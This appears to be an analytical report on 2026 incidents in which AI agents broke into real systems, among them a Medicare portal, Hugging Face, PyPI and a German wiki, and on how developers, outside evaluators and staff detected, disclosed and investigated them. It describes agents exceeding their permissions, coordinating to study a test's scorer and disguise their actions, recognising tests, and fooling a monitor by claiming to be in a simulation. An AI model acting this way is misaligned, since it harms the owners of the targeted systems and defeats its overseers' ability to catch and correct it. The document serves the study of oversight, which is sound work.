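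One outside defence did work. A model had uploaded a harmful file to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Narayanan and Kapoor have this sort of routine protection in mind, and it works without any theory about AI. Like Hugging Face, though, PyPI dealt with the intrusion only on its own systems and had no effect on the source. Nobody traced the file to Anthropic until Anthropic read its own records.

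The July search missed the oldest of the four cases, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January. The search had relied on an AI agent to locate the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a whole set of them, including those of this break-in. Anthropic found the case in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate, and published the finding on 9 September. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, draws attention to the gap of about seven months between the break-in and its discovery.

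No human stopped any of these runs, and Anthropic found out afterwards what the models had done, so by the definition used so far, nobody caught them. In one case the model stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic later restarted it from various points in the record, it carried on attacking in most attempts. In the January case, the model tried and failed to abort its task, then broke into other systems. An AI agent trying to quit a hacking test is unusual enough to serve as a warning if someone is watching for it.

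### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's own search found that one of its experimental models had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The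 prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute were told nine days after the email arrived, and the public was told on 24 September.

The report step failed twice here, first inside OpenAI and then, more briefly, inside the Australian government. OpenAI's failure is harder to excuse, because it knew about the incident for a month before Services Australia did. The agency's staff could still confirm the weakness in mid-September, so an intruder with worse intentions could have used it throughout that month. OpenAI has apologised for the incident and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

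The email was also inaccurate. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI said in a statement relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. In both accounts, the model did not reach individual patients' records. The change may reflect a more complete review, but an agency deciding how urgently to react had only the milder account.

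Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why Services Australia had not detected the intrusion itself and why OpenAI had taken so long. The model had first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but that agency's access controls blocked it, which shows that ordinary security can stop a misbehaving system even when nobody knows it is there.

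### What reporters brought out

OpenAI told Services Australia about the portal, but the takeover of the German wiki became public only when Reuters reported it on 4 September. According to *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story in Mint, the agents had also hijacked "a host of other sites", and OpenAI had chosen not to disclose any of this. Some employees already knew, and the company's decision-makers probably did too, since OpenAI could not otherwise have chosen to stay silent.

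One of Google's Gemini models gained access to the systems of three real companies during a test in May. Google confirmed this around 19 September, after a press report. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google is at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge in 2026 that its model had got into real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face and less than a week after Anthropic disclosed its own case.

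The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The same kind of behaviour preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, though probing a site falls short of breaking into it.

The accounts of Meta, Google and the American sites leave several of the four facts open, which the dashes mark.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed | When the public learned |
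|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching its records on 23 and 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | Anthropic, gathering records for METR in August | About 7 months | 9 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, searching its records, by 12 August | Up to 55 days | 24 September |
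| OpenAI: German-language wiki | Earlier in 2026 | — (staff knew weeks before publication) | — | 4 September, from Reuters |
| Meta | — | — | — | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | — | — | About 19 September, after a press report |
| OpenAI: US government sites | Summer | — | — | Late September |

### One discovery led to the next

Anthropic says it searched because of what OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI searched its older runs for the same reason and found the Medicare case. So the first three discoveries with known dates all resulted from Hugging Face noticing an intruder in July. The fourth resulted from it indirectly, because Anthropic was collecting records for an investigation of the first three.

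Optimists can take encouragement from this. In the simple calculation at the start, each sign had a separate chance of leading to a catch. Here, one catch worked as a warning shot should, raising the chances of all the others within days, including some at a competitor. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

This dependence is also a weakness. Anthropic's records from January and April had been available for months, but the company checked them for break-ins only after a rival's public embarrassment. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder or kept quiet, these cases might well have gone undiscovered. Disclosure mattered as much as detection, because a developer that learns of a break-in and says nothing, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, gives other developers no reason to check their own records.

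Journalists were good at getting companies to admit what had happened, but there is little evidence that they shortened the time it took to notice a break-in, which determines whether anyone can still stop it. Employees already knew about the wiki, and Google's test was about four months old when the company confirmed it.

### The missing denominator

These cases don't show how reliably developers find their break-ins, because a list like this can include only the break-ins that somebody eventually found. Suppose people have found nine break-ins by AI models this year. That would be 90% of the total if the models broke into ten organisations but only 10% if they broke into ninety, and the newspapers would have carried the same nine stories in either case. Nobody knows the real total, so nobody can calculate the share found. Even that share would overstate the share caught in progress, since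 several of the known break-ins had finished long before anyone learned of them.

Lists of break-ins drawn up in the autumn of 2026 lean towards those discovered quickly, because a break-in from May that takes a year to surface cannot yet appear on them. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than in the known cases. The rush of disclosures in August and September is also only weak evidence that break-ins were becoming more frequent, because companies had just started searching.

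Searching a fixed set of records partly avoids this problem, because it also counts the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic's three cases involved six of 141,006 runs, a rate of about one in 23,500. Another developer could run the same kind of search and compare its rate with Anthropic's, and Anthropic could repeat the search next year to see whether its own rate had fallen.

How alarming the rate looks depends on which runs are counted. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. Seven runs out of 481 million is a minute fraction, but most of those runs probably never gave the model a way into anyone's systems. It is more useful to know how a model behaves when it has a way in. Anthropic simulated the situation with a hacking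 test that had no permitted solution, and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the file to PyPI, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these figures are probably too high, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the rates of one in 23,500 and 82% describe much the same behaviour, measured over different sets of runs.

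A search can also miss cases. If it finds a share *s* of all cases and turns up four, the likely total is about 4/*s*, which is four if the search is perfect and eight if it finds half. Anthropic's first search found three of the four cases now known, so its *s* was at most 0.75. The wider search found all four again, but this is weak evidence that it would find others, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. A fairer test would be for an outsider to plant invented break-ins among the records and count how many the search finds.

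The wider search could miss some kinds of misbehavior. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it was not designed to find a model misbehaving inside the company's own network. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first stage had flagged. A model checking another from the same family may fail in the same way, and Anthropic has found an example. When it tested one of its existing AI monitors on the PyPI case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. With that written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Claude did identify this case during the search, but any case that both Claude and the monitor missed would be absent from the count.

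OpenAI said its review covered "billions" of runs, which is too vague to calculate a rate of incidents. The review was still producing results well after August. In its September statement OpenAI described activity on the websites of four Australian agencies, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice about a sixth Australian government site. Some of this activity was minor. For example, the material downloaded from the health institute appears to have been public already. The same article reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had found no unauthorised contact with government systems there. Such a statement is much more credible if the company has reviewed its records, and how credible it is depends on how thorough that review was.

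### "Misconfigured tests"

The companies' defence is partly sound. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were ordered to break into a target, which turned out to be real because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests. They also ran without the safeguards on the public products, as OpenAI's models did in July. Anthropic therefore said in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). OpenAI stresses that the model in the Medicare case was an internal experiment, never meant for release, and lacked the full set of safeguards.

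The evidence supports the claim about safeguards fairly well. Anthropic took the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its public products and ran them over the records of the first three cases. In each case, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, and a single flag is enough to end a session. A customer would therefore have had great difficulty getting a public Claude model to do the same things.

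Anthropic itself has since undermined the claim that the models were merely misinformed. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It had rerun parts of the PyPI case with the evidence altered to make it clearer that the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Publishing this was against the company's interest, which is a reason to take it seriously.

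A misconfigured hacking test can explain why a model attacks the wrong target, but that defence fits the Medicare case even less well, because nobody had asked that model to break into anything. It was asked to use published statistics to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Albanese said the agent found a way round clear restrictions.

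Even if the defence is right about why the models got out, the argument for relying on institutions depends on people noticing when they do. Leaving a test machine connected to the internet is an ordinary mistake that inspections exist to find. One such mistake let a model out in January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that anything was wrong until late July. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal what they were doing, so these break-ins were about as easy to find as any could be. If a model did cover its tracks, its break-in would be among those that Anthropic's search was least likely to count.

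## Outside testers and investigators

A company that searches its own records also decides what to look for and how much to publish. Outsiders may look for different things and have less reason to withhold what they find. But in 2026 the outsiders who examined misbehaving models closely did so with the developer's permission, and its conditions determined much of what they could learn.

Outside testers usually test a model briefly around the time of its release. On 26 June, METR (2026) published one such test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

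Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later were copies of a different model, which OpenAI had built for research and did not intend to release. The public would have learned nothing about that model even from a flawless test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let outsiders see much more. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked in its offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

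The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the design of the test had encouraged them. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July. It excluded how the agents had learned to behave this way, how well OpenAI had responded and whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the investigators could say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions.

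Within those limits, they added much to the company's account. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had organised themselves, and one became a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little of their budget left to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result.

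The investigators also found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said they broke in to steal solutions to the test, but the agents hardly needed any. An agent in ExploitGym proves that it has broken into its target by producing a piece of secret data called a flag, and within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. However, they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

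OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have just submitted their flags. Agents that expected an inspection studied the inspector and practised falsifying the evidence, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that inspection will restrain AI systems. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 run records that METR examined contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else. Every case the investigators found was a small trial aimed at the scorer, but outside investigators depend on those same records, and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot.

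### What the investigators could not judge

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days and about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 records from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. To see how much was still missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Anthropic's July search overlooked a set of records and would have benefited from a similar check.

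Better records could not fill every gap. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of the research model, and the investigators could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked even its own researchers from using it. They could not test whether it would do the same thing, or something worse, in other situations. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems happened outside the dates the investigation had agreed to cover, although agents with that much access might have altered the records the investigators were reading. METR thinks this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

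The three investigators also couldn't read all the evidence themselves. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). Even if the records averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this could weaken the investigation.

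The AI agents used for the analysis made errors. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described an attacker's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators had another agent check the case, it suggested that the third agent might have been too harsh. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

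In August this credulity was mostly a nuisance. It would be far more serious if the agents under investigation were trying to mislead people. An investigating model with the same inclinations might then accept their excuses or help cover for them, which would be a correlated failure. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but METR is not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

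### How independent the investigation was

The investigators thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI admitted them while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them more than a thousand unredacted records, let them question nine of its researchers and gave them more data when they asked. Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

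The forecaster Peter Wildeford said the terms made real independence impossible. Other critics objected that OpenAI had set the dates and approved the questions, and that it could choose not to invite anyone next time. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the details of the attack.

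The investigators concede part of this. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Those conclusions seem independent. They overturned the first account of the motive and described in detail how OpenAI's agents had plotted against OpenAI's test. But the terms did harm by leaving out the questions that matter most for preventing the next attack. Nobody from outside asked how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a pattern or whether the remedies would work.

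After OpenAI's admission in July, and before the August investigation began, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outsiders to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that quicker, narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts in the meantime. The August investigation, one of those narrower inquiries, established what the agents did but could not look for the root cause.

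Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body for AI incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The NTSB can investigate an air accident without the airline's consent. It can subpoena evidence, speak to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. In this case, the closest equivalent to wreckage is the research model that OpenAI locked away. An investigator with similar powers could have ordered OpenAI to keep the model in working condition and run it under supervision.

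Arnold and Llerena propose that the new body investigate only after a clear trigger, that it examine only the incident, and that some confidential information have legal protection. These limits address many of the objections a developer could fairly raise, without giving the developer any say over the questions, the power that mattered most in August.

### A test by the UK AI Security Institute

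Outsiders can also find danger without waiting for a developer to report an incident. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents in its own cyber tests had taken 19 actions it had not authorized, across 10 of 122 runs. METR cites the institute's incident report in noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

Because the institute knew how many runs it had made, anyone can calculate the rate at about 8%. If the runs were independent of one another, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. A tester needs only about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that common at least once. The break-ins in Anthropic's first search were much rarer, at about one run in 23,500, and a tester making 122 runs would have had roughly a 0.5% chance of seeing anything that rare. Small outside tests can therefore find frequent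 faults, but finding rare ones will mostly depend on someone reading the developer's own records.

Tests like these also create some of the danger they are meant to measure. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins all began when someone asked a model to hack and trusted the containment around it. An outside tester has to build and monitor the same kind of containment. Its staff have accepted the risk, but the owner of a server that an agent can reach from the test has not. The owner may not notice a break-in, as Anthropic's victims did not. A government tester faces the same risk, so it needs live monitoring and the power to halt a run, both of which OpenAI lacked in July.

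### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. More generally, it argues that companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and in that time a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the model that will replace it. Much of the risk also depends on the company and its procedures. For example, an outsider who receives only the model cannot check whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

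Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for a study it published in May. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But the companies took part voluntarily, and occasional studies can miss a model that a company trains and uses between one study and the next.

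Apollo's remedy is *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo wants to be one, so it stands to gain from the idea, but the July attack supports its argument well. In September Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

Anthropic has gone further so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions,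 which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so METR appears to have won some concessions in the negotiations.

Redactions can still remove important evidence, as the first weeks showed. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help its competitors. Readers can see that evidence is missing and often what kind it was, but they cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions. METR's judgement is worth more than Anthropic's own assurance, but much of the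 evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so it would have helped to let other experts see it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two have other business together, including a joint business group announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this arrangement alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory they have other significant business with. The letter is right, because an evaluator that hopes to sell Anthropic's products to its own clients has a reason to find them safe.

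OpenAI began with a trial in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, always with an escort. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions. OpenAI says it has since repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

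On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose its partners well but gave them far less access than Altman promised. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the staff's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR proposed a broad survey but will instead study misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat.

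The terms that outsiders accepted in 2026 differ most in who controls publication.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The finished model, its reasoning, a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | Internal code, documents, some staff | Broad summary only, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
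| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July and August | Records of about 1,300 runs, messages, nine researchers; not the main model | OpenAI could redact; the investigators could say whether it mattered |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; METR can dispute redactions in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
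| NTSB after an air accident | Whatever it can subpoena, plus wreckage and records | The investigators have legal authority to tell the public |

The terms became considerably more open in under six months, but a developer under less public pressure could reverse that. They also cover only access and publication. Evaluators inside a company might see a warning sign months before the public would, and recognise one that busy staff had explained away, but they would still have to persuade somebody at the company to halt a run.

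### When a model recognises the test

Outside evaluators also face models that recognise a test and behave better during it. A year ago Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of automated tests, and that a model which knows it is being tested may follow its ethical guidelines more strictly, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați*. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Developers are trying to make tests look more like ordinary work. In June, OpenAI described a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model in place of the old one, and said that this made the model less likely to notice that it was being tested, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026). Embedded evaluators, unlike other testers, can read records of a model's ordinary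 work, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

### Watching from outside

Another proposal from 2026 doesn't require the developer's permission. It is to watch for loss of control through open sources, meaning traces that anyone can find, such as strange edits to a website or a harmful file in a public software library. Several incidents that year left such traces, including the takeover of the German wiki, the file on PyPI and the early probing of Hugging Face.

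Monitors of this kind could make the report step much more reliable. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, but it would have gained little from its silence if a public monitor had already listed the takeover. A public list would also give other developers a reason to search their records, as OpenAI's disclosure did in July.

The hard part is establishing whether an AI model caused an incident and, if so, which one. Human criminals and vandals also deface wikis and upload harmful files, and a trace rarely shows which model left it. Even with its own servers' logs, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. An investigator with only public data would usually know less, and would see no sign of a model that misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network.

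## Dissent by boards and staff at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Catching a model of that kind depends on the developer's own staff and directors. Members of both groups have objected to their companies' conduct several times since 2023. Their objections include five different acts, which give the objector very different amounts of power, though people tend to call them all whistleblowing.

| Act | Example | What it can force the company to do |
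|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | An OpenAI researcher proposes in August 2026 that developers avoid models whose reasoning nobody can read | Nothing, unless someone with authority agrees |
| Board decision | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman in November 2023 | Whatever the company's rules allow, if staff and investors go along |
| Report to an authority | Former OpenAI employees appeal to two state attorneys general in 2025 | Whatever the law lets that authority order |
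| Leak or public resignation | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic in September 2026 | Nothing directly, since it works through publicity |
| Collective letter | Staff of several developers sign "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 | Nothing, unless the signatories threaten to leave |

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal authority to do so. It governed the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial business at the time, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

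The board's decision to remove Altman lasted about five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to take them unless the directors resigned. Many of these employees stood to gain from a planned share sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion and was in doubt without Altman. He returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a 2024 letter to him. He regained his board seat in March 2024, according to Silicon UK.

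In this case the directors did use their authority, but their decision was reversed. Although a board can dismiss an executive, employees and investors largely decide whether the company survives the dismissal. The directors also explained very little, which gave the staff no reason to side with them.

The episode is weaker evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous AI system than it may seem. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. Employees would also find it much easier to accept a halt to one training run than the loss of a popular chief executive, and a board might win their support by showing them an alarming log. But the same engineers would have to carry out the order, and any director considering one now knows that three directors lost their seats after the dismissal.

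### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI used to give departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused when he resigned in April 2024. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox in May. Within about a week OpenAI released former employees from the promise not to criticise it and said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause.

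One refusal and some good reporting had changed a policy that affected every employee. But the policy was easy to change, because the documents were indisputable and OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clause. The company did not change how it built or tested its models, and its safety researchers kept leaving. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Resignations like these can draw attention to a problem, but they also leave the company with fewer people who would recognise an unusual log entry.

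OpenAI had fired two other researchers that April, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described the firings as following an internal power struggle.

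Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast in June. The blogger Zvi summarised it in *OpenAI #8* and warned readers that it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign the staff letter against the board and had written a memo about what he considered weak security. According to him, the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI later said it appreciated the security concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the document.

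### Asking for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this problem because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal, as DailyAI's *Former OpenAI employees publish ‘Right to Warn’ open letter* also noted.

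The signatories asked developers for four commitments:

- Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned shares.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

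The last one is the hardest for a company to accept, because in practice the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. But without it, a company could ignore every report it received.

OpenAI had already given up the agreements targeted by the first commitment. It answered the letter by citing its existing channels, including an anonymous hotline. It had announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, but VentureBeat noted that many of the members were current directors. Legislators later took up the gap in whistleblower law.

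In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees and more than twenty other experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, Fortune reported. Both attorneys general had the power to compel the company. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped that part of its plan. Other groups had also campaigned against it, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit.

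This case shows how much legal power matters, since Altman could outlast his own board but OpenAI had to satisfy two state governments. However, the dispute concerned a public corporate plan, and the authorities had months to consider it. It is much harder for a regulator to learn that an agent has taken over a server. No regulator is publicly known to have heard about any of the 2026 break-ins from an employee.

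### Resignations and a mass letter in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and objected in the New York Times to advertising in ChatGPT. Both gave their reasons for leaving, but neither identified a particular system that ought to be stopped.

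On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, staff at several developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. More than 1,100 people had signed at launch. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. OpenAI employees contributed 394 of the signatures.

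In "Pacing the Frontier", a remarkable number of people asked governments to limit the industry they work in. They kept working, so their employers lost nothing by waiting. The staff letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 had far more force, because over 90% of the company's employees signed it and threatened to leave at once.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, a few days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which he called a "holy s—" moment. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

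KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. Soon afterwards, Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing AI development. It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced them, because METR's report and the July letter had already made such endorsements more likely. His warning also rested largely on an attack by another company's agents, which the public already knew about. The warning spread alarm about the industry very effectively, but it gave no one a new reason to halt a particular model at Anthropic.

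### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, written by Wall Street Journal reporters and published in the Hindustan Times, describes the weeks before the dismissals, beginning with an internal objection.

During the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Such a model might be more capable, but anyone monitoring it would have less to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal,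 which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

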